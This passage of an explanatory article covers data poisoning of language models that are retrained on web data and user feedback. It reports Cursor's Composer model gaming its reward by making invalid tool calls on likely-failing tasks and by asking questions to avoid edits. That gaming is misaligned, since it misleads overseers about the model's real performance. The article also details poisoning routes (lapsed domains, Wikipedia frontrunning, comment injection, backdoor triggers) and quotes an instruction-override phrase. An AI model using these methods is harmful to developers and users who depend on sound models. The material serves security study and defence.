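# Poisoning AI models that keep learning from internet data, and what fixed-model threat models leave out

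## What is data poisoning, and how does it differ from attacking a finished model?

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. The attacker plants or alters material that the developer later trains on, so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. The attacker doesn't need to break into the developer's computers. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, collect much of their training text from the public web, where almost anyone can write. In an attack on a finished model, the attacker gives it a hostile or misleading input while it is in use, without changing the model itself. Security researchers have distinguished between the two since at least 2006, but the distinction is harder to draw when developers repeatedly give a model more training after it is in use.

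### How a model gets its behaviour

A language model is a long calculation that uses a very large set of numbers called weights. Training changes the weights, but ordinary use does not, even if the model processes a thousand pages of text in a day's conversations.

Training happens in stages. In pretraining, the model adjusts its weights to get better at predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a large body of text. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual pretraining dataset as trillions of tokens of uncurated text scraped from the web. The pretrained model has broad abilities but is awkward to use, because it continues text rather than answering questions. Developers therefore fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset, and this changes the weights again.

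Fine-tuning comes in several forms, which overlap in practice. Supervised fine-tuning shows the model good answers and trains it to produce similar ones. Preference tuning uses judgements about which answers are better, such as ratings or thumbs up and down. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scoring procedure grades them, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a typical sequence: pretraining, supervised fine-tuning on good answers, training a separate "reward model" on human comparisons to predict which answers people prefer, and reinforcement learning using the reward model's scores. Pretraining uses plentiful, low-quality data, while the later stages use scarce, high-quality data.

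A checkpoint is one saved version of the weights. Deployment means putting a checkpoint to work for users.

Now suppose a developer updates a coding assistant every month. The assistant suggests code to programmers, who can give each suggestion a thumbs up or a thumbs down. At the end of the month, the developer collects new threads from several programming forums, fine-tunes the current checkpoint on those threads and the month's ratings, and deploys the new checkpoint. This cycle is called an update loop. An attacker who wants to change what the assistant suggests next month can try posting on the forums, which anyone can do, or rating suggestions, which anyone with an account can do.

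### What poisoners want

The crudest aim is to make the model worse. In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed how an attacker could do this to SpamBayes, a spam filter that learns from past email. In their experiments, the attacker sent spam padded with long runs of words from legitimate messages. The filter trained on these messages as spam, learned to associate ordinary vocabulary with spam, and began to block ordinary mail. An attacker with access to just 1% of the training messages could make the filter useless. The equivalent attack on the coding assistant would flood the forums with broken answers, making its suggestions fail more often for everybody. Vassilev and colleagues note that developers can usually detect such damage by watching standard performance figures.

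A poisoner may instead want to plant one belief or preference without changing the model's other behaviour. Zhang and colleagues tested this on models that they pretrained from scratch for the experiment. They wrote sets of dialogues in which a user asks for a comparison and the assistant always favours the same side, such as HP printers over Epson, or a false answer to a factual question. One of their models, with seven billion weights, told a user that Texas was slightly smaller than California, even after the researchers had fine-tuned it on clean data to be helpful and safe. Anyone who asked about the topic could get the planted answer, without using any special wording. Slant can also spread to questions that the poisoned examples don't cover. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) describes a laboratory study in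 which 100 to 500 politically slanted responses, placed among fine-tuning data, shifted a model's politics in this way. In the coding assistant, a planted preference might be a habit of recommending one software library that the attacker maintains.

The remaining aim is a backdoor, a behaviour that the model learns in training and shows only when the input contains a chosen trigger. Early experiments often used a meaningless string as the trigger, such as "cf", an example Fendley and colleagues mention. A trigger can also be a phrase, a sentence structure, a writing style or a topic, which makes it far harder to spot in training text. *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (2023) separates static triggers, such as fixed words or phrases, from dynamic ones, whose form changes with the design of the attack.

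Backdoors matter a good deal for coding assistants because these assistants train on code from strangers. *You Autocomplete Me* (2020) tested attacks on code-completion models, including one based on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. In the data-poisoning version, the attacker could only add files to the open-source projects used to train the model. The trigger was the surrounding code of a chosen project. In three case studies, when a programmer worked in that project, the poisoned model suggested an insecure option, such as a weak encryption mode or an obsolete security protocol, with 100% confidence. In other projects, its confidence in the same bad suggestion fell below its level before the attack. A company testing the model on its own, untargeted code would have seen nothing wrong, or even a slight improvement.

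The visible symptom of an attack does not always reveal its aim. Zhang and colleagues also trained models to produce gibberish, which was a backdoor rather than plain degradation because it depended on a trigger. The trigger produced gibberish in up to 100% of responses, and without it the poisoned models produced no more gibberish than clean ones.

### Measuring an attack

Almost every poisoning experiment reports an attack success rate, the share of test inputs on which the model does what the attacker intended. If researchers put the trigger into 200 coding requests and the assistant answers 150 of them with insecure code, the rate is 75%. When the goal is a matter of degree, such as making a summary insulting, they may score each output between 0 and 1 and take the average. An unpoisoned assistant also writes insecure code some of the time, so careful experiments report the clean model's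 rate for comparison.

The second figure, accuracy on clean inputs, is the share of ordinary, trigger-free inputs that the model still handles correctly. An attacker who wants to stay hidden needs it to stay high. Strictly speaking, accuracy can be measured only where there is a right answer, and much of what a language model writes has none. Fendley and colleagues therefore use the broader term "clean performance" and let the measure vary with the task. The choice of measure limits what a result can show. For example, when Zhang and colleagues report that their gibberish models behave normally without the trigger, their evidence is perplexity, roughly how improbable a text looks to another language model. Normal perplexity shows that the answers are not gibberish, but they could still be worse than before.

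### Attacks that leave the weights alone

An inference-time attack works through the input to a model in use and leaves its weights unchanged. ("Inference" means running a trained model.) The best-known form is the jailbreak, in which a user words a request to get around the restrictions on what the model may produce.

Prompt injection exploits the fact that a language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stretch of text. Vassilev and colleagues compare this with the old flaw behind SQL injection, in which a website treats what a visitor types as a command to its database. An attacker can type "ignore your earlier instructions" directly into a chat, or hide instructions in a web page, email or document that the system later fetches for someone else. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang,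 2026) distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking by what goes wrong. A jailbreak makes the model break its safety rules, while prompt injection makes the system treat an attacker's content as instructions, so that it may then leak private data or misuse a tool.

A page can also do harm without containing any instruction. Suppose the coding assistant can search the web, and a programmer asks it how to encrypt a file. The search returns a tutorial that is confident and well written but wrong, and the assistant passes on the advice without checking it. The error came from the page rather than from the assistant's weights.

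### The deletion test

That same tutorial could also be on a forum from which the developer collects training data. An attacker can therefore use one page for either route, and the user sees the same bad advice in both cases. Published categories do not always separate the two. OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*, an entry in a widely used list of security risks, describes a scenario in which an attacker biases a model by manipulating training data "or using prompt injection techniques". It treats the two attacks as one scenario, although they require different repairs.

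An investigator can tell the two apart by deleting the page, starting a fresh conversation and asking again. If the bad advice stops, it was coming from the input. If it persists, it is in the weights, because training on the page has slightly changed millions of numbers and deleting the page doesn't reverse those changes. Fixing the model then requires more training or a return to an earlier checkpoint.

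Bad advice can persist after the page is gone even if it isn't in the weights, because systems keep copies. A search index may hold an old version, a company may have loaded the page into its own document store, and some assistants save notes from one conversation to the next. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list retrieval stores and persistent memory among the places where poison can remain. So the tester should also switch off search, document stores and memory before concluding that the weights are the source, and should ask more than once, because a model's answers vary.

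The opposite mistake, concluding that the weights are clean because the behaviour stops when the page disappears, is more dangerous. The page may have contained only the trigger. Zhang and colleagues describe such a use of their gibberish attack, in which a publisher could put the trigger on its web pages so that any poisoned model that fetches them produces nonsense. Deleting the pages would stop the nonsense, but the backdoor would remain and could be activated if the trigger appeared elsewhere. Vassilev and colleagues observe, in their account of predictive models, that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both the training data and the later input. Backdoors therefore don't fit well into any scheme that classifies each attack under either training or use.

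### Threat models and the split of 2006

Whether a system is secure depends on the attacker, so a security analysis needs a threat model, which is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do, and when they can act. For the coding assistant, the attacker might want programmers to adopt a weak encryption setting. They might know which forums the developer collects from but not how the model is built, and be able to write posts and cast ratings before the monthly collection but not edit the training set. Changing any of these assumptions changes the analysis. Zhang and colleagues also specify their attacker, who can insert documents up to a fixed limit but cannot choose the order in which the model is trained on them, does not know the model's design and has no control over the later fine-tuning. A fixed-model threat model is one in which nothing the attacker does can change the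 weights under analysis.

The division between attacks on learning and attacks on what has been learned goes back to *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006), which was written with intrusion detectors and spam filters in mind. The paper classified attacks by whether they let something harmful through or make the system unusable, by how narrow their target is, and by their influence on training. The last of these distinctions is the one that lasted. "Causative" attacks alter the training process through the training data, while "exploratory" attacks leave training alone and probe the system to discover information about it. This definition of exploratory attacks was a little narrower than today's notion of an inference-time attack. The same group widened it in *The security of machine learning* (2010), which defines an exploratory attack as one that exploits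 a classifier's mistakes without affecting its training. For example, a spammer who disguises telltale words is making an exploratory attack, while one who first sends harmless messages containing the words of next month's spam, and waits for the filter to retrain on them, is making a causative attack. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* adopted both terms and used the word "poisoning" for causative attacks.

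The theory of learning from hostile data is older than the distinction between poisoning and attacking a finished model. Barreno and colleagues credit Michael Kearns and Ming Li, who proved in 1993 that a learner can in general keep its error rate below ε only if an attacker controls less than ε/(1+ε) of the training data. For an error rate of 5%, that limit is about 4.8%.

Nor did the 2006 paper assume that training happens once. Its authors warned that a system which keeps learning may make causative attacks easier, and that gradual ones may be hard to detect. They backed this with a small mathematical model. A detector draws a sphere of fixed radius around the average of its past data, accepts whatever falls inside and retrains on what it has accepted. The attacker places points at the very edge, the average shifts, and the sphere creeps towards an input that it used to reject. To move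 it by D radii within T rounds of retraining, the attacker needs at least

$$M \geq \left(\frac{T-1}{T-D}\right)^{T-1}$$

points. Moving it three radii takes at least 27 points in four rounds, but only 10 in ten rounds, and the minimum never falls below about 7 however long the attacker waits. The model flatters the attacker, who knows everything and supplies all the data. If the detector starts with honest data, the bound rises to about 19 hostile points for every honest one.

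Poisoning has also happened outside the laboratory. Vassilev and colleagues list three deployed systems that attackers targeted: Google's Gmail spam filter, the malware-scanning service VirusTotal, and Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew in 2016 after less than a day on Twitter. They write that in each case the attackers crafted their poison after the system's first release and relied on the system continuing to update.

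## How does internet data reach a model that is already in use?

Developers of language models also keep updating their systems after release, but at very different speeds and with different kinds of data. New text can reach the weights of the next version by at least six routes, though much of the new text in a chatbot's answers does not arrive by any of them.

### The update loop

Number the checkpoints 0, 1, 2 and so on, and write θ_t for the weights of checkpoint t. The update loop then has four steps:

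1. The developer deploys checkpoint t.
2. While people use it, the developer collects a data set, D(t).
3. The developer filters D(t) and trains checkpoint t further on what remains.
4. If the result passes the developer's tests, it replaces checkpoint t and becomes checkpoint t+1.

In symbols,

$$\theta_{t+1} = \mathrm{Train}(\theta_t, D(t)).$$

For the coding assistant with monthly updates, D(t) is the month's forum threads and ratings. Some developers instead retrain from an older checkpoint or from scratch. This discards the current weights but not necessarily the old data, because a new crawl can collect last year's pages if they are still online.

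D(t) can depend on how checkpoint t behaved. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) describes a feedback data set as triples (x, y, f), where x is the user's prompt, y the response and f the rating. The user chooses x and f, but y always comes from the current model. If the coding assistant never suggests a certain library, nobody can rate that suggestion. Forum threads depend on the checkpoint less directly, for example when programmers post an assistant's code to ask why it fails. Anyone who changes the behaviour of checkpoint t therefore changes some of the data that will train checkpoint t+1.

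### Crawled pages, posts and third-party data

In continued pretraining, a developer runs the pretraining stage again on newer text. Anyone who can publish a web page can write some of this text, but the developer decides what to collect. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists public web pages, forums, blogs and posts among the company's sources. GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler for training data, skips sites whose owners exclude it. OpenAI also filters out hate speech, adult content, spam and sites that aggregate personal information, and takes steps to remove duplicates.

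Those filters target types of content and risks to privacy. A polite, original tutorial that recommends a weak encryption mode has none of the listed faults. xAI (2025), the company behind the Grok chatbot, applies quality filters and removes material such as violent content, but warns that Grok may still repeat false information from its public training text.

Social networks can supply posts directly. X, formerly Twitter, says on its help page that it may share public posts with xAI to train and fine-tune Grok, along with profiles and metadata such as engagement and reposts. Outsiders can therefore contribute likes as well as text, though X does not explain how training uses them. *Conclusion of preliminary investigation X formerly Twitter* (2025), a notice from the FDPIC, the Swiss data-protection regulator, reports that it became known in early summer 2024 that X's operator was training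 Grok on users' data. Fortune (2024) reported that Meta had similarly acknowledged training on public Facebook posts. Neither X nor xAI says in these documents how often new posts enter training.

Developers can choose who supplies the smaller data sets used for supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI uses data from partner companies and from human trainers and researchers. Human reviewers, whom X calls AI Tutors, review some of Grok's data sets. Outsiders have less direct access to fine-tuning data, but a partner's data set may come from the web, and its buyer may know little about where each document originated. X's terms also allow fine-tuning on public posts, so scraped text can enter at this stage.

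OpenAI also increasingly uses synthetic data, which its own models help generate, and this gives D(t) another link to earlier checkpoints. If a poisoned model generates examples for its successor, it could pass on a planted preference even after the original page is gone.

### Conversations and ratings

When developers use ratings for preference tuning, users write the prompts and choose the ratings, while the model writes the text that they rate.

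Most data-use terms say only that a company "may" train on conversations, which does not show that it does. But OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* states that ChatGPT improves through further training on people's conversations unless they opt out. Sharing is on by default for personal accounts on the Free, Plus and Pro plans, according to OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on*.

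In August 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, changed its consumer terms and asked Free, Pro and Max users to choose whether it could train on their chats and coding sessions (*Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*, 2025). The choice covers new or resumed sessions. If a user agrees, Anthropic keeps the data for five years instead of 30 days, though it does not use deleted conversations for future training. Anthropic presented the change as giving users a choice. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, read the revised privacy policy as a move from opt-in to opt-out, because it allows training unless the user disables the setting. Because Anthropic keeps the data longer, a conversation with one checkpoint could help train another several versions later.

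When a ChatGPT user rates a response, OpenAI may use the entire conversation for training, even if the user has opted out of training. X has a similar rule for Grok. A single rating can therefore add many turns of user-written text to D(t).

These controls protect people who don't want to contribute data, but they don't stop a poisoner, who can leave sharing switched on. With Grok, a poisoner may not even need an account. xAI says that in some regions outside the EU and the UK, people who use Grok without logging in cannot opt out of training.

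The published filters again concern privacy. OpenAI reduces the amount of personal information in its training sets, and Anthropic filters or obscures sensitive data. Neither company's document describes a check for dishonest or coordinated ratings, though both companies may well have such checks and prefer not to advertise them. Neither document gives a schedule for training on feedback.

### Reinforcement learning on live traffic

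Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI models, has the best-documented update loop. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jain (2025) explains how the company trains the model on users' reactions.

In a simplified version of the scheme, the model earns a reward of 0.75 when the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 when the user rejects it, and 0 when it shows nothing. If p is the chance that the user will accept, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

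$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25.$$

Showing the suggestion is worthwhile only if p is above 25%. The production version also accounts for the suggestion's size and possible jumps to other places in the code.

Training then shifts the weights in the direction that raises the average reward J. The calculation relies on a standard result, the policy gradient theorem:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P,\; a \sim \pi_\theta}\left[R(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\right].$$

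Here s is the state of the user's code, P describes how often each state occurs, a is the model's action, R is the reward, and π_θ(a | s) is the probability that a model with weights θ takes that action. The average is over actions sampled from the model with its current weights. Once training changes the weights, the old records no longer match them, so Cursor has to deploy the new checkpoint and watch what users do with it. Cursor therefore has a reason to keep the loop short and to make D(t) depend on checkpoint t.

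In September 2025, one round of deployment and collection took 1.5 to 2 hours. Tab was handling over 400 million requests a day, so a round would cover roughly 25 to 33 million requests if traffic were even. Not all of these can be used, because some users forbid training. Jain reports that the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher acceptance rate.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes the same approach for Composer, Cursor's model for longer coding tasks. Each cycle begins with billions of tokens from interactions with the current checkpoint. Cursor converts users' reactions into rewards, adjusts all the weights, tests the new version and deploys it if performance has not dropped significantly. The cycle takes about five hours. Cursor reports that in a live comparison using Composer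 1.5, the share of edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. These results show that ordinary users' reactions change what the next checkpoint does.

Users control much of this data because they write the requests, supply the code and decide whether to keep an edit. The code may include files written by strangers, such as an open-source library. Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview* says that the company may train on code, prompts and editor actions only when a user setting called Privacy Mode is off. Cursor says the setting is on by default for Enterprise teams. The Composer post describes tests of the finished checkpoint but no screening of individual interactions for manipulation. Tests of general coding ability could miss a backdoor, as they would have in the code-completion experiments in *You Autocomplete Me*.

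Jackson and colleagues also report two faults that arose without an attacker. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid call to a tool, such as one for reading files. Because discarded examples carried no penalty, Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by keeping those examples and counting them as failures. Later, Composer began to respond with clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward scheme did not penalise it for code it hadn't written. Staff noticed that the rate of edits was falling and changed the scheme. In both cases, a rule for turning use into training data changed the model's behaviour, which then changed the data for the next cycle.

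### Records of agents at work

An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, for instance by opening web pages or running commands. A record of its session can contain text from every page it read. If a developer fine-tunes a model on such records, the people who wrote those pages supply part of the training text, even if they have never used the product.

OpenAI's terms permit some training of this kind. OpenAI may train on the pages a user visits in ChatGPT Atlas, its browser with ChatGPT built in, if the user turns on "Include web browsing". The setting is off by default. OpenAI excludes pages that block its crawler, GPTBot, but an attacker would leave a page unblocked. If a user has enabled training on ChatGPT conversations, OpenAI also applies that choice to conversations in Atlas. Codex, the company's coding agent, has a separate control for training on what OpenAI calls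 "full environments".

None of this shows that OpenAI regularly fine-tunes a browsing agent on its own sessions. Research on robots describes such a loop more explicitly. In *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning*, Hu, Sun and Zheng (2026) consider a developer who pretrains a world model, which predicts the result of each action, and periodically fine-tunes it on records from deployed robots or simulations. Their experiments, which run in simulation, support the idea that agents can learn this way, but they aren't evidence about commercial web agents.

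### Models built on other companies' models

A company can take another developer's weights and train them further, as Cursor did with Composer 2.5. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, the company started from the openly available weights of Kimi 2.5, continued pretraining on a large body of code and then used reinforcement learning in simulated coding tasks. In The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026), a Cursor vice president says that about a quarter of the computing power used for the previous version, Composer 2, had gone into the base model.

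Two companies therefore chose the training data for one set of weights. Moonshot AI, which made Kimi, chose the original training text, and Cursor chose the rest. A downstream developer can filter its own data but may be unable to inspect its supplier's. Users may not know that there is a supplier. Cursor did not name Kimi when it first announced Composer 2, an omission its co-founder later called "a miss".

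By default, OpenAI does not train on data from its business products or API. Anthropic's *Data policies* describes a similar rule for commercial use of its coding tool, with an exception for customers who agree to share their data. These promises bind only the supplier, so a company that runs its support chatbot on an open-weight model can still fine-tune it on its own customers' messages, with whatever filters and schedule it chooses.

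### Does the model learn continually?

In the loops that companies have described in detail, training produces a separate checkpoint that then replaces the old one. Even Cursor's models have fixed weights while a given checkpoint serves users. "Repeatedly updated" is therefore more accurate than the words companies often use, which suggest a model changing as people talk to it. OpenAI, for example, writes that it "continuously" improves its models.

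X warns that a model already in service may keep learning from ordinary use even after a user opts out, and gives its own recommendations as an example of a feature powered by Grok. X does not say whether this means frequent changes to the model's weights or a stored profile of what each user likes.

New information can also appear in answers through retrieval, when the system looks something up and adds it to the model's input. X says that Grok can search public posts and the web in real time. A post can therefore influence an answer soon after publication, long before any training run. OpenAI uses separate crawlers for search (OAI-SearchBot) and training (GPTBot), so a site owner can allow one and block the other.

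Internet data can also reach a model through memory, the notes that some assistants carry from one conversation to the next. According to OpenAI, Atlas can create "browser memories" from pages a person visits, unless the person has hidden them from ChatGPT. A false note in memory affects the person whose memory contains it, a false page in a search index can affect anyone whose question brings it up, and a change in the weights reaches every user of the checkpoint.

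Retrieved text can still reach the weights later. Suppose Grok finds a misleading post, repeats its claim and receives a thumbs up. X's terms allow xAI to train on the user's input and Grok's answer. If it does, the post's claim enters D(t) through the conversation, even if no training crawler collected the post. A filter that checks only crawled pages would miss it.

### Hours, months and missing schedules

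The companies' own accounts support a precise update frequency for only two of these products.

| System | Outside data that may train it | Published update frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab | Accepted and rejected suggestions | Every 1.5 to 2 hours (September 2025) |
| Cursor Composer | Users' reactions to its work | As often as every 5 hours (March 2026) |
| ChatGPT | Public web text, conversations, ratings | None in the terms |
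| Claude | Conversations and coding sessions, if the user allows it | None in the terms |
| Grok | Public web text, X posts, conversations, ratings | None in the terms |

Jain wrote in 2025 that most other providers trained on static data sets or used paid labellers, and released a new named model only every few months. This is a competitor's summary, and it seems partly inconsistent with OpenAI's statement about training on conversations, but it does show how much update frequency can differ. At one checkpoint every five hours, Composer could go through more than 400 in three months, while a developer with quarterly releases would deploy one.

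A product's name does not reliably show how often its weights change. Cursor can replace Composer with a new version several times in a day without renaming it, and an outsider cannot tell from a chatbot's name whether its developer does the same. A release date also does not show how old the training data is. A model released in October might have been trained on posts from September or conversations from several years earlier.

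Larger gaps concern what goes into D(t). OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI do not state in their terms what share of training data comes from users, how much weight one person's ratings carry, or how long data are held before training. Stanford CRFM, a research centre that grades AI developers on disclosure, found in its *xAI Transparency Report* that xAI gave some information about the role of usage data in training but did not directly answer the question. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* lists the additional pretraining and fine-tuning data for Composer 2.5 as undisclosed. Cursor joined SpaceX in August 2026 and now works on Grok models with its new parent (Cursor, 2026). Cursor's data-use page allows training of "our models" on users' code but does not specify whether that includes Grok.

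## Can outsiders get their text into the training data?

A hostile web page can poison a model only if a developer collects the page and doesn't filter it out. In most early poisoning experiments, researchers altered the training set themselves, trained a model on it and measured the damage. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two cheap ways an outsider could make such alterations.

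### Expired domains and well-timed edits

Both routes exploit a delay between the moment when somebody checks the data and the moment when somebody saves it.

The first route works on datasets that are lists of links. LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned images, contains web addresses and captions but not the pictures, partly because of storage and copyright. Anyone training on it downloads the pictures from their original sites, perhaps years later. If a site's owner has let the domain name lapse, a stranger can buy it and put a different picture at the old address, while the caption in the dataset stays the same. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the people who compiled the list and the people who download from it see different content.

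"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" estimates that an attacker could control 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, for $60 a year by buying lapsed domains. Older datasets were more exposed because more of their domains had lapsed. With $1,000, the attacker could control at least 0.61% of FaceScrub, a set of celebrity photographs from 2014, but only about 0.05% of LAION-400M.

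An old list is a risk only if people still use it, so the researchers bought six lapsed domains for each dataset and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They poisoned none of these, because their server returned an error message instead of a picture. They tested the effect of poison only in the laboratory, on their own model. Swapping 1,000 images in its training set made it misclassify a chosen picture in the intended way 60% of the time.

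The researchers also looked for signs that someone had already used this attack, such as domains that had new owners and now served different pictures. They found none in LAION-400M. In a smaller dataset, Conceptual Captions 3M, the one suspicious domain belonged to a speculator who was showing advertisements.

The second route uses Wikipedia, which publishes snapshots of its articles twice a month. Developers train on these snapshots. Volunteers often undo vandalism within minutes, so a false edit made at a random time will probably miss the snapshot. But the snapshot software worked through the articles in a predictable order. An attacker could therefore edit an article shortly before the software reached it, and the snapshot would keep the false text even after a volunteer corrected the live page. The paper calls this frontrunning.

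Carlini and colleagues used 18 months of Wikipedia's edit history, rather than making edits themselves, to estimate how accurately an attacker could predict the right moment to edit and how long bad edits last. They concluded that about 6.5% of English articles were open to the attack. In other languages, the figure ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. These estimates assume that Wikipedia would let one person edit on a huge scale, which the researchers expect rate limits and bans to prevent. Those obstacles matter much less to someone who wants to change only ten articles.

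After the researchers disclosed the problem, the maintainers of six datasets, including LAION-400M, published a cryptographic hash for each image. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes at all, so a downloader can discard any image that no longer matches. The researchers also added this check, as an option, to the most popular download tool. The check stops the attack but also discards many harmless images, because resizing an image changes its hash. Of the 3.3 million images in Conceptual Captions 3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Three large datasets that appeared after the first version of the paper had no hashes.

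The researchers suggested that Wikipedia snapshot its articles in random order, or hold each snapshot back until trusted editors had corrected it. Researchers at Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness, but the paper does not report that Wikipedia adopted either remedy.

Most pretraining text for language models can't be poisoned through either route. Much of it comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The archive stores the pages themselves, so buying a lapsed domain cannot change copies already saved. Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, an openly published pretraining corpus.

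### From a comment box to a corpus

To reach the rest of the web, an attacker could write in the comment sections of other people's sites. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often such a comment would end up in a training corpus. Their attacker owns none of the pages and does not know which of them a crawler will visit. Their analysis, which they call HalfLife, has three stages:

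1. Injection: can an outsider put text on the page?
2. Capture: does that text appear in the copy that the crawler saves, and in the plain text that software then extracts from it?
3. Curation: does the page survive the filters that developers apply before training?

The chance that a comment gets through is the product of the three probabilities, each calculated for the pages that passed the stage before:

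$$P(\text{include}) = P(\text{injectable}) \times P(\text{captured}) \times P(\text{not filtered}).$$

For the first stage, the researchers scanned 181,857 pages from a 2025 release of Common Crawl and found comments on 3.4% of them, or roughly 6,200 pages. For the second, they took stored copies of pages with comments and replaced real comments with question-and-answer pairs averaging 37.5 words. They then ran the extraction software used for Dolma 3, and 71.9% of the planted comments survived.

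The third stage used Dolma 3's filters. Simple rules about such things as length, repetition and blocked addresses let through 28.8% of the pages. A check for English passed 40.4% of those, and a classifier that scores quality passed 47.1% of what was left. Together the filters kept about 5.5%. The whole sum is therefore

$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013,$$

or 0.13%. If an attacker wants 250 poisoned documents in the corpus, a number that was enough to plant a backdoor in one set of experiments, they need to try about 250 / 0.0013 ≈ 190,000 pages.

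That total counts pages picked at random, and nearly all of them have no comments. The attacker can skip those pages and needs only about 6,300 comments (250 / (0.719 × 0.055)) to appear online.

The estimate also needs correcting in the other direction, because a page with comments may not accept new ones from strangers. In a separate count of 372,883 pages with comments, Graf and colleagues found that only 84,429, about 23%, had forms that anyone could use without an account. If those pages are otherwise like the rest, the chance per random page falls to about 0.03% and the number of pages to try rises to about 820,000. The attacker still needs only 6,300 published comments, but has fewer places to post them. Spam filters and moderators would remove some of the attacker's comments, but the researchers could not tell how many from saved copies of the pages.

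Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% is about twice Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3. The comparison is fair only if an attacker tries every page in the crawl, which nobody could do.

The researchers simulated posting the comments, but the crawl data and filters were real. To check that the simulation was realistic, they set up private copies of WordPress, the software behind most of the comment sections they found, and posted comments there. The text appeared in both the saved page and the extracted version.

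The filters let comments through because they evaluate a whole page at a time. Pages with their original comments passed at a rate of 7.2%, which was not significantly different from 5.5%. The researchers also had a language model rewrite the planted comments over several rounds using feedback from the filters, but this did not significantly improve survival. Both results suggest that whether a comment survives depends mostly on the article above it. If so, an attacker who chooses well-written pages could get an above-average survival rate without improving the comments.

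Advertisements, which also place an outsider's words on somebody else's page, did not work as a route into the training data. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 archived pages and found no text advertisements. About 93% of the slots were empty because advertisements load only when a browser runs the page's code, which Common Crawl's crawler does not do. When the researchers loaded 10,000 pages in a full browser, most slots filled, but 76% held their content in a separate frame that the text extraction could not read. The text that did appear was Google's own topic suggestions or stray code, none of it written by advertisers.

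Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text into cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues tested this on four kinds of poison, using between 257 and 310 documents for each. Fluent claims that one company's product was better than another's survived in 65.3% of the documents. Examples of a model answering harmful requests kept their content 70% of the time, but the trigger meant to set off the behaviour survived in only 6.7%. Gibberish answers survived in 1.2%, and answers that repeated the question word for word survived in 1%. Rewriting would therefore break most backdoors that depend on an odd string of letters, but leave many ordinary-looking falsehoods in place.

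All of these figures come from one set of filters, which favours English. Stripping out comments before training would reduce the 71.9% to nearly zero, but the large AI companies do not publish enough about their pipelines to show whether they do this.

### Propaganda in the archives

Propagandists are already publishing on the live web. The best-known case is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that republish Russian propaganda in dozens of languages. It published about 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025), a report for NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. The American Sunlight Project, a research group, suspects that the network's real audience is machines, and calls the tactic "LLM grooming", though its article in the Bulletin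 of the Atomic Scientists describes the motive only as a "potential intent".

Stronger evidence of intent comes from a different Russian operation. *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) describes leaked plans from the Social Design Agency, a Moscow company under Western sanctions, for imitation reference sites meant to influence chatbots. One plan for Germany involved 200,000 web pages and the monthly "training" of six AI platforms, according to a Ukrainian translation of the report in Головне в Україні. The plans show what the agency wanted to do, or wanted its clients to pay for, but not whether any model learned from such pages.

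*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by DFRLab, a research unit of the Atlantic Council, found roughly 40,000 of the Pravda network's English pages in Common Crawl by November 2025, compared with 37 a year earlier. A single monthly release of Common Crawl holds about two billion items, and 40,000 is 0.002% of that. The share would be much larger among pages on a subject that few other people write about. DFRLab forecasts that the material will "almost certainly" skew future models, but the audit could not test this.

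Pages in the archive don't necessarily end up in training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), for example, describes a multilingual model whose developers removed the network's domains from their data.

To find out what a model had actually learned, DFRLab used Llama 3.1 405B Base, an open-weight model from Meta. Researchers gave it the first sentence of a known article and checked whether it continued with the article's own words. The model's training data end in December 2023, before most Pravda articles existed, so the test could not settle anything about Pravda. It did give mixed results for older propaganda:

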